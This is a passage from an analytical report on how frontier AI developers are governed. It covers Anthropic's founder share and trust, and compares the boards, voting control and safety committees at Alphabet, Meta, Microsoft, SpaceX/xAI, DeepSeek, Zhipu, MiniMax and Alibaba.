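An investor who owns 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the general vote, because Class A as a whole has 49.9%. That stake would cost up to about $40 billion at the offer price. Even if every other Class A holder voted the same way, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%.

In practice the founders' lead is larger, because they own Class A shares too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million for each founder on 30 September 2026, or about 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic's valuation of $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies about 13.3 billion shares of all kinds. The founders therefore own roughly 13% of the company. Since Amazon and Google hold 28% in non-voting shares, the founders have at least 18% or so of Class A. Adding those votes to the special share gives the following rough picture:

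| Holder | Share of the stock | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 13% | 59% |
| Amazon and Google | 28% | 0% |
| Everyone else | 59% | 41% |

These estimates treat all the founders' listed shares as votes they can already cast, although the list includes some stock options.

The special share is also more durable than ordinary dual-class stock, because it carries 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The founders could eventually sell all their other shares and still win every general vote, though The Tech Portal reports that they can't sell most of them for up to 365 days after the offering.

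### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder control was added to the prospectus late. The first draft had no founder share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's reading of the successive drafts. Under that draft, the trust would have elected most of the directors, and no one would have had a fixed majority of the general vote. A later draft added the founder share, Class F, and Reuters reported the plan on 28 September.

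Founder LLC owns the Class F share. Its original members were all seven co-founders: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Each remaining member has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. While all seven remain, any four of them can direct the whole 50.1%. Dario Amodei, who owned only about 2% of Anthropic according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, has one vote like the others, so he and Daniela would need two more founders to form a majority.

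If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three on a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes with 60% overall. So the public shareholders' votes can decide the result, but only when the founders can't reach a majority.

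The founders' share has no expiry date. The Standard describes its end only loosely, as the point when most of the co-founders are "out of the picture". The board would then split into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms and one group up for election each year. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

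A buyer couldn't elect a majority of Anthropic's board while the trust still elected four of the seven directors. The staggered terms would therefore matter most if the trust had also lost those seats. The filing allows for this possibility. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Because the law on public benefit corporations gives directors so much discretion, that duty would be a much weaker safeguard than trustees who can replace them.

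### Who sits on the board

The table shows the board as loops described it on 7 October 2026, with roles from the later filings.

| Director | Background | Who elected them | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder | Common shareholders | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder | Common shareholders | President; chairs the board; nominating committee |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Preferred shareholders | |
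| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | Trust (inferred) | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis; joined 14 April 2026 | Trust | Safety and risk committee |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 | Trust to fill | |

The vacancy left the board with six directors, three elected by the trust and three by the shareholders, so the trust no longer had a majority. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. That would have let him decide the matter if the board had split evenly over a risky release. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but by then it had left the seat empty for more than four months.

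Outside investors also seem to have lost a board seat in the offering. Before it, holders of preferred shares, the kind private investors usually buy, elected Razavi separately. Shareholders now fill all three seats that the trust doesn't control through the general vote, so the founders can decide whether Razavi stays.

Zinner reports that the prospectus requires an additional approval for one of the trust's four seats, but he doesn't say who gives it. If the founders do, the trust can freely choose only three directors, as many as the founders choose, and neither side has a majority without the other's agreement. If someone independent of the founders gives the approval, the condition matters much less.

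Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both have run large organisations, and Narasimhan works in an industry where regulators require evidence that a product is safe before it goes on sale. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has two. Reuters' account of the filing doesn't mention any power for the committee to halt a release. One advantage of Anthropic's committee is that the trust elected both members and can remove them, so they don't owe their seats to the managers whose work they examine.

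Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of its board. Nasdaq therefore doesn't require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on it, which gives her a role in choosing directors. She also belongs to the committee that is told in advance about new trustees.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

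Under the 2023 design, the trust could be amended in three ways. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders. They could also agree one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, so that route should have closed in February 2026. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement even if the trustees objected. The lawyers called this third route "a kind of failsafe" for investors and said that the required supermajority would grow over time.

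Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had therefore never shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

By the autumn of 2026, the company's charter contained no such override. loops found only a procedure for turning Class T into ordinary shares, which needed the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. He presumed the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of 7 October. Anthropic then adopted a new charter for the offering. Zinner's account of the final prospectus confirms that the trust still elects four directors, but leaves unclear whether shareholders can take that right away.

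Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, writes in his summary that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He may be thinking of a specific rule about Class E, which belongs to employees. But the accounts of Class E are vague. Popular AI describes its votes as covering "specified protections", which sounds more like a right to block changes than a right to impose them. If employees can only block changes, they could help defend the trust but not overrule it.

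The other possibility is that the shareholder supermajority is still in the trust agreement and that Class F counts towards it. The founders' 50.1% isn't a supermajority, so for a threshold of *t* percent, they would also need (*t* − 50.1)/49.9 of the Class A votes. Their own Class A shares would supply about 18% of those votes. The thresholds below are illustrative because the real one is unknown.

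| Threshold | Class A votes needed | Needed from holders other than the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% of the class | About 15% of the class |
| 75% | 50% of the class | About 32% of the class |
| 85% | 70% of the class | About 52% of the class |

The founders could plausibly reach a two-thirds threshold with the added support of their employees' shares alone, but to reach 85% they would almost certainly need outside investors too. Before the offering, the supermajority clause mainly protected investors from the trust. If Class F shares now count towards the supermajority, the clause mainly protects the founders, because no supermajority is possible without them.

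Mowshowitz's reading is plausible but unconfirmed. If he is wrong, trustees who lost confidence in Dario Amodei could have him dismissed, and the founders would have no formal way to bring him back. If he is right, the trustees can restrain the founders only when enough employees side with them. Employees can also exert pressure without votes, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they threatened to leave after Altman's dismissal.

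### Protecting the mission or concentrating power

Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that safety sometimes costs money and ordinary shareholders may not want to pay. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The filing also warns investors that the company may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. An activist fund that wanted Anthropic to release models faster could not win a board seat without help from the founders or the trust. A rival or a foreign investor also could not take over the company by buying its shares.

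Anthropic faces commercial pressure from its spending commitments as well as from its investors. According to Zinner, it has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. The company has plenty of cash for now, but in the long run it needs rapid growth to pay these bills, so it could be unable to afford a long pause even if it were safe from its shareholders. Several of its suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment, though Zinner notes that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

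The founders also have a financial interest. At the offer price, each of them owned about $20 billion of Class A stock. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but they could still want the price to rise so that they have more to give away. The trustees have no such stake, which is a good reason for them, rather than the founders, to make the final decisions on safety.

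Critics of the arrangement worry more about how few people it empowers. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020. Some have known each other for over a decade, and two are siblings. Popular AI points out that the founders' judgments about safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years, and that neither shareholders nor customers can replace the founders. The law professor Jesse Fried made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about Ben & Jerry's, where the parent company, Unilever, couldn't easily remove members of the independent board.

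Seven founders with equal votes are less dangerous than one founder with all of them, because four colleagues can outvote a chief executive who behaves recklessly. Equal votes help less if all seven make the same mistake, such as underestimating a risk or deciding that Anthropic had to build a dangerous system before a rival did. Founder LLC would not correct such a mistake. Only the trust has formal power to do so, and its value depends on who the trustees are, whether they fill their seats on the board, and whether anyone can overrule them. Publishing the trust agreement would show whether anyone can overrule the trustees, and loops argues that a company with Anthropic's mission owes the public that disclosure.

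## How much can the boards of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI restrain their leaders?

Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders at Meta, and Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX, so their boards can restrain them only as far as they allow. Alphabet's board can restrain its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but not the company's two founders, who together hold most of the votes. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors could dismiss its chief executive, Satya Nadella, without any one shareholder's consent.

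| Company and date | Directors | Independent | Is the chief executive also chair? | Largest blocks of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, April 2026 | 10 | 7 | No | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% |
| Meta, May 2026 | 12 | Apparently 11 | Yes | Zuckerberg, about 61% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | About 12 | Nearly all | Yes | No controlling holder |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI), June 2026 | 9 | Apparently 6 | Yes | Musk, about 82% |

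Alphabet's figures come from its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends to shareholders before their yearly vote. Meta put 12 directors up for election, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) labels Zuckerberg as not independent, and he seems to be the only one.

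The main source for SpaceX is its preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which lists eight directors, five of them as independent. The venture capitalist Roelof Botha became the ninth director soon after the June share sale, according to Quartz (2026). He also appears to meet the legal test for independence.

### Alphabet's founders and its risk committee

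Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in December 2019 but stayed on the board. They own about 11% of the voting shares but cast 52.7% of the votes, because most of their shares carry ten votes each. Together they can replace the whole board in a single year, since every director stands for election annually. Neither has a majority alone, so the other shareholders could decide the result if the two disagreed about a director.

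Pichai is much easier to restrain. He has less than 1% of the votes, and John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, chairs the board. The independent directors meet without Pichai at every regular board meeting. They can also hire outside advisers without management's consent, so they could commission their own review of a model if they doubted what managers told them. They could also dismiss him, but they would be very unlikely to do so against the wishes of both founders.

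Ram Shriram and John Doerr, two of the seven independent directors, joined the board when Google was a startup, in 1998 and 1999 respectively. Doerr chairs the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, whose funds put about $120 million into a recent funding round for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Alphabet states that Doerr has no material interest in that deal. The board may well be right that both directors are independent under the exchange's rules, but 27 years on a board with the founders could still make a director reluctant to oppose them.

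In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee can inspect any of Alphabet's records and question any employee. But Alphabet's summary of the committee's duties doesn't mention AI or any power to stop a product.

The risk committee has the same three members as the Audit Committee, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025. The risk committee, which existed for less than three months of that year, met once. Ferguson and Chávez work for investment firms, and Washington is a senior executive at the software company Salesforce. Hennessy and Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, have the strongest scientific credentials among the independent directors, but they sit on the committee that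 nominates directors instead.

### Google DeepMind's failed attempts at outside governance

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a division of Google and has no independent board. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, classes it as part of a for-profit company. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Pichai. If Hassabis thought a model was too dangerous to release and Pichai disagreed, Hassabis could appeal to Alphabet's directors or resign, but no separate board could back him.

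DeepMind's founders tried to put a check on Google's leaders. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, it promised an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology. Google never announced who sat on that board or what it decided.

In March 2019, Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Thousands of employees objected to one of them, Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

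DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more autonomy, including a legal structure similar to a nonprofit's. They argued that a single company should not control the most powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021, and DeepMind did not get the independence it wanted.

Google could end any of these efforts without anyone else's consent. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust hold shares that give them a legal right to choose directors. DeepMind's founders sought a separate legal structure only after they sold their company, when their main remaining leverage was the threat to leave.

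At Google, internal councils now do much of the reviewing that an outside body might have done. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from very capable systems. Under the February 2025 version of Google's safety framework, bodies such as these were to approve the plan for dealing with any model that reached a warning level for a dangerous capability.

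The councils probably understand the models far better than Alphabet's directors do, and they can act earlier in development. But their members are employees. Google may usually follow their advice to hold back a model, but they have no independent power to enforce it if Pichai disagrees.

### Meta's board and Zuckerberg's majority

Zuckerberg has been Meta's chief executive since 2004 and its chair since 2012. A shareholder proposal on the investor network PRI's page *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his voting power at more than 61% and his economic interest at 14%. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them and return to the job.

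Meta's 2026 annual meeting showed how little shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg can do about a director they dislike. Peggy Alford chairs the committee that sets executives' pay and nominates directors. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, she received only 56.3% support, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen received 87%, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg's votes would have kept Alford on the board even if every other shareholder had voted against her.

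In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission limited Zuckerberg's power over the board on one subject, privacy. Its settlement with the company, then called Facebook, required an independent privacy committee of the board, whose members Zuckerberg cannot remove by himself. The committee covers AI where Meta uses personal data to train or run its models, but not dangers such as cyberattacks. The settlement shows that the law can protect particular directors from a controlling founder without taking away the founder's shares, but no regulator has required a similar committee for AI safety.

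### How xAI became part of SpaceX

xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. The following month it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole."

xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024 without announcing it. When it sued OpenAI in November 2024, it still told the court that it was a Nevada benefit corporation, and it repeated the claim in May 2025. The change became public in August 2025.

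Dropping benefit corporation status after 13 months made little legal difference at xAI, since a benefit corporation's directors have wide discretion and Musk controlled the company anyway. xAI did, however, no longer have to file the annual report that Nevada requires of benefit corporations. More importantly, the change shows that a public purpose offers little protection against a controlling owner who can delete it.

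xAI acquired X, Musk's social network, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX then acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. In its accounts, SpaceX treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control, which means that Musk was effectively on both sides of each. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that SpaceX's listing paperwork did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the second deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The group argued that these departures should have prompted a fresh look at what xAI's assets were worth.

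SpaceX's board now oversees a frontier AI developer as well as a rocket company, a satellite network and a social network. The prospectus describes two committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and neither list of duties mentions AI. The audit committee oversees compliance with the law, which should include the European, Californian and New York rules on AI that the prospectus lists as risks to the business. Overseeing a dangerous capability that no law covers would fall to the full board, which Musk chairs.

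### What SpaceX's shareholders can do about Musk

SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive. Under the company's charter, only the holders of a majority of its Class B shares can remove him from the board or from his leadership positions. These shares carry ten votes each, and Musk owned about 91.6% of them after the offering, so his removal would require his own vote.

The charter also lets Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, which is five on a board of nine. All shareholders vote together on the other four, and Musk has about 82% of those votes. He could lose his majority of the overall vote and still choose most of the board, as long as he kept most of the Class B shares.

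His directors also have many other ties to him and to the company:

- Antonio Gracias runs the investment firm Valor. SpaceX's related-party debt connected to Valor came to about $9 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Business Reporter. SpaceX doesn't count him as independent, but he sits on the committee for pay and nominations. As a controlled company, SpaceX is exempt from the rule that would keep him off it.
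- Donald Harrison is a senior executive at Google, which does business with SpaceX and competes with xAI. The board counts him as independent because payments between the companies were no more than $200,000 or 5% of either company's revenue, whichever was greater. For Google, 5% of revenue is many billions of dollars.
- A member of Botha's family has worked at SpaceX since January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO*. The article calls independence on this board "a narrow, legal sort".

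Shareholders who can't win a vote might normally go to court, but SpaceX requires them to take all their claims to binding arbitration, which rules out class actions. Large pension funds objected in a letter reported by Fortune (2026), saying they knew of no major US company that had gone public on such terms.

In March 2026 a federal jury in a class action by investors found that Musk had broken securities law with two statements he made in 2022 while planning to buy Twitter. The jury rejected some of the investors' claims, and Musk has challenged the verdict. If SpaceX's shareholders believed he had misled them in a similar way, they would probably now have to bring their claims one at a time in private.

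SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law gives its directors and officers further protection. A 2025 statute lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before suing directors on the company's behalf. The Next Web put SpaceX's value at around $2.5 trillion in June, so a 3% stake would be worth about $75 billion. Even a shareholder with that stake would generally have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas also lets listed companies restrict who may put a proposal to a shareholder vote.

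Regulators can still act against a leader whom shareholders can't restrain. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Musk, accusing him of misleading investors in his posts about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid a $20 million penalty and gave up the chair of Tesla's board for three years. A reckless decision about an AI model would give the SEC a similar case only if the company had also misled investors about it.

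### Microsoft without a controlling founder

Each Microsoft common share carries one vote, and no founder or family holds a controlling block. Bill Gates left the board in 2020. The largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the votes. Shareholders could therefore replace directors who failed to control Satya Nadella, the chief executive, if enough of them agreed.

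Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has also chaired its board since 2021, so he leads the meetings of the board that oversees him. A lead independent director offsets this to some extent. Alphabet's board looks better on this point, even though its founders control the company, because different people serve as chair and chief executive.

Microsoft's board has assigned responsibility for AI more explicitly than Alphabet's has. The remit of its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee includes AI alongside subjects such as privacy, competition and digital safety, which makes it harder for directors to claim that no one was responsible for AI. But the committee's role is to advise and review, and unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it has no known power to halt a release.

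Dispersed ownership probably does not explain even this modest difference. Alphabet's founders could support a similar committee, and Microsoft's shareholders are under no obligation to want one. Fund managers hold shares in thousands of companies and seldom have the staff to question one developer's safety tests. Dispersed ownership makes a board freer to act against its chief executive, but gives it no particular reason to do so over safety.

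### How shareholders voted on AI in 2026

Shareholders can put their own proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass, but a large vote in favor can embarrass directors into acting.

Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals on 5 June 2026. Four concerned AI, covering board oversight, misinformation, the use of data, and water consumption. The board opposed all ten, and they all failed. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that promotes responsible investment, had urged shareholders to support the proposal on board oversight, which would have added AI to the Audit Committee's charter.

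With Page and Brin opposed, no proposal at Alphabet could have won more than 47.3% of the total votes, even if every other shareholder supported it. The official results are therefore misleading at first sight, because a proposal that receives 24% has won more than half of the votes the founders don't control.

Meta (2026) reported that shareholders with about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in its meeting on 27 May. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so these shareholders had about 5,181 million votes in total. Zuckerberg had about 3,419 million of them, according to corpgov, and voted against every shareholder proposal. The other shareholders had about 1,762 million votes.

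A proposal on oversight of AI data use received 10.2% support, or about 528 million votes. To find the support among other shareholders, subtract Zuckerberg's votes from the total and from the votes against. He cast none in favour, so that number stays the same:

528 million ÷ (5,181 million − 3,419 million) ≈ 30%

The same method gives these results for other proposals:

| Proposal at Meta | Reported support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
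|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | About 19% |
| Publishing results by share class | 20.1% | About 59% |
| Ending the dual-class structure | 26.5% | About 78% |

These estimates are slightly low because they count every vote present as a vote for or against. Some shareholders abstained, and brokers generally can't vote on such proposals unless their clients tell them how. If 200 million votes went uncast on the AI data proposal, for example, support among other shareholders would be about 32.5%.

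Both AI proposals would have failed even if Meta had one vote per share, because about 70% of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control went against the more popular one. But his control defeated two proposals that most other shareholders supported, one to end the dual-class structure and one to have Meta publish vote results by share class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026), Michael Frerichs, had urged shareholders to support the second, which would have removed the need to calculate how shareholders other than Zuckerberg voted.

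Microsoft's shareholders voted similarly in December 2024, when about 36% of votes supported a proposal for a report on how the company obtains data to train AI. Microsoft has no founder's block of votes to exclude, so this figure is directly comparable to the 30% at Meta. Shareholders at both companies showed interest in how AI developers use data, but neither vote came close to a majority. The subject is also only distantly related to catastrophic risk. Investors have ordinary financial reasons to care about it, because using people's data without permission can lead to lawsuits and fines.

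### The companies' defence

Alphabet defends its share structure by saying it provides "long-term stability and growth" and flexibility in a competitive industry. The usual argument for such structures is that a founder who can't be outvoted can spend for years on research that impatient investors would cut.

Some evidence suggests that founder control does not hurt investors. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Lichtenberg reports these figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. But the share structure may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies may be better able to persuade investors to accept weak voting rights. Three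 years is also a short test of long-term thinking, and share prices reflect little of the harm to people who own no shares.

Anthropic also defends founder control on safety grounds, but that argument depends entirely on the founder. Control can protect a cautious decision from impatient shareholders, but it protects a reckless one from worried shareholders just as well. Anthropic's trust could at least check its founders, while Meta and SpaceX have no similar body.

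Alphabet also argues that its existing committees are enough. In opposing the proposal on AI oversight, the board said that all the directors share responsibility for AI's strategic and human rights risks, that the committees already cover its legal and operational risks, and that the directors have "unparalleled technical and scientific depth".

This argument has some merit. Nearly all of Alphabet's products now use AI, and a separate committee could lead the other directors to treat it as someone else's problem. The company is also in a stronger position than Blue Bell, the ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. Alphabet's directors have a monitoring system at least in outline, with yearly risk assessments and regular reports from managers.

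But the proposal asked only for a change to a committee's charter, which would have put very little burden on Alphabet. The change would have made three named directors responsible for asking about AI, and shareholders could have held them accountable for doing so. The board's technical expertise would also be more reassuring if Hennessy or Arnold sat on the risk committee.

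## How are leading developers in China and France governed?

None of the leading developers in China and France is known to have anything like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. The Future of Life Institute classes DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba's cloud business as for-profit companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it almost completely. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with the lowest share of independent directors that the exchange allows. Alibaba has a larger share, but a group of its partners can nominate most of the board. Mistral, the leading French developer, is private and is not required to have a board.

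| Company and date | Who chooses most of the directors | Independent directors | Board committee for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, November 2026 | Liang Wenfeng | Unclear | None known |
| Zhipu, April 2026 | Shareholders | 3 of 9 | None known |
| MiniMax, April 2026 | Shareholders, with extra votes for two executives | 3 of 9 | None by name |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | The Alibaba Partnership nominates, shareholders vote | 6 of 10 | Unclear |
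| Mistral, September 2026 | Depends on its articles | Unclear | None known |

### DeepSeek and its founder

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside money until June 2026. That first round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). In November the company raised about 100 billion yuan more, which reduced Liang's stake from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

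Liang has more of the votes than his stake suggests, because most outside investors in the November round put their money into a partnership that owns DeepSeek shares instead of buying shares directly. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages this partnership, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), which cites China's company registry. The partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

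In this type of Chinese company, shareholders vote in proportion to their ownership unless the articles of association (its internal rules) provide otherwise. On that basis, Liang directs at least 84.7% of the votes (67.4% + 17.3%). Shareholders elect the directors, so he can choose them all. He can also change the articles, which requires two-thirds of the votes.

China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund is an exception. It invested directly in DeepSeek in June and kept its voting rights, according to a story by The Information. Reuters could not verify the story at the time, as its report in The Standard noted (*China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*). The Wall Street Journal's sources later described the same arrangement and put the fund's investment at around $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most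 valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. That would buy about 0.3% of DeepSeek at a valuation of just over $50 billion.

The Chinese government has far more power over DeepSeek as its regulator than as its shareholder. The state holds 0.3% of the votes, too few to decide anything against Liang. CIW's newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) says the state got "the only outside seat", but its evidence is of voting rights rather than a board seat. State-owned investors also supplied more than a fifth of the outside money, according to World Journal, but most of those that joined the partnership would have no vote.

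It's unclear who sits on DeepSeek's board or whether any of its directors are independent. Chinese companies must register their directors' names, so the names should be obtainable. But a private company doesn't have to appoint independent directors or explain how its board works. Information about DeepSeek has sometimes come out only through other companies' disclosures. Caixin, for example, got its figures for the June funding round from a filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly. With so little disclosed, outsiders can't tell whether anyone at DeepSeek oversees safety.

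DeepSeek has hired the bank CITIC Securities to prepare for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. To list, DeepSeek would have to disclose more about itself in a prospectus, and mainland rules would require at least a third of its directors to be independent.

### What Hong Kong requires of listed companies

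Hong Kong's exchange also requires independent directors to make up at least a third of the board, with a minimum of three. The New York Stock Exchange normally requires a majority. In Hong Kong, at least one independent director must have expertise in accounting or finance, but none needs knowledge of AI. When the exchange assesses independence, it considers factors such as whether a director recently worked for the company, has business dealings with it, or owns more than 1% of its shares.

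Hong Kong is stricter than New York about how long a director can count as independent. It is phasing in a rule that directors stop counting as independent after nine years on a board, and the rule will apply fully from 2031. John Doerr and Ram Shriram, who have sat on Alphabet's board since the 1990s, would not count as independent under this rule.

The exchange also limits what founders can do with extra votes. It allows "weighted voting rights", its term for structures such as dual-class shares, but caps them at ten votes per share. Every share has only one vote on a few matters, including electing or removing an independent director, choosing the auditor and changing the rights of a class of shares. A founder in Hong Kong therefore can't use extra votes to remove an independent director, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. But the founder can still use them to elect the other directors,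 who may make up two-thirds of the board.

Companies with weighted voting must also have a corporate governance committee made up entirely of independent directors. Its job is to check that the company is run for all its shareholders, not whether its products endanger anyone else. No Hong Kong rule requires a committee on AI safety.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu had nine directors in April 2026, three of them independent, according to etnet's *Company Information*. Liu Debing chairs the board and Zhang Peng is chief executive, so Zhipu follows the exchange's recommendation to separate the two jobs. An independent director resigned around May, according to FinancialReports' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, which uses Zhipu's legal name. That would have left Zhipu with two independent directors, one below the exchange's minimum. The exchange allows three months to find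 a replacement.

Caproasia names Liu and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie as key controlling shareholders. Liu held 20.82% of the shares when the company listed on 8 January. Hong Kong generally uses "controlling shareholder" for a person or group with at least 30% of the votes, so Liu must need allies' votes to reach that level. In July, Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI launches US4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). If it sold them all and Liu bought none, his stake fell to about 19.9%. He and Tang would have great influence over who joins the board, but enough other shareholders voting together could outvote them.

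MiniMax's founder has a stronger position. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Yan Junjie as both chairman and chief executive. He and another executive director, Yun Yeyi, hold the shares with extra votes. The nine-member board has four executives, two other directors who aren't independent, and three independent directors. If all nine directors vote, the four executives need only one more vote to approve a risky release, even if all three independent directors object.

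MiniMax's *Investor Relations* (2026) lists four board committees, for audit, pay, nominations and corporate governance. The audit committee also oversees risk management, according to FinancialReports' *MiniMax Group Inc*, so AI safety could be part of its remit. But as at Alphabet, no director is specifically accountable for AI.

There may be more oversight below board level. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Zhipu and Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to assign responsibility for safety inside the company. But the people responsible may be employees, like the members of Google's internal safety councils.

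### How Alibaba's partnership nominates directors

At Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that develops the Qwen models, a group of partners called the Alibaba Partnership can nominate up to a simple majority of the directors. Alibaba states that each nominee needs a majority of the votes at the annual shareholders' meeting. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else as an interim director until the next annual meeting, so shareholders can block a particular person but can't easily take the seat away from the partnership.

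Changing this right takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, so shareholders casting just over 5% of them can block a change. Hong Kong's exchange treats the right as a form of weighted voting, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), even though the partners' shares carry no extra votes.

Alibaba's partnership had 17 members in July 2025, down from 26 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Alibaba tightens partner ranks* (2025). The partners choose new members themselves, as the trustees of Anthropic's trust do, but the partners are mostly Alibaba's senior managers and must own its shares. This structure protects the managers' control from shareholders and gives nobody outside management a similar role.

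In August 2026, Alibaba (2026) listed ten directors, six of them independent. If the other four were the partnership's only nominees, the partnership would be short of a majority. It could then add three directors before shareholders voted, which would give it seven of thirteen seats and end the independent directors' majority.

In recent years, Alibaba's board has had one committee for sustainability and another for compliance and risk. Either could oversee AI safety, but it isn't clear from their titles whether either does.

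### Communist Party organisations and ethics committees

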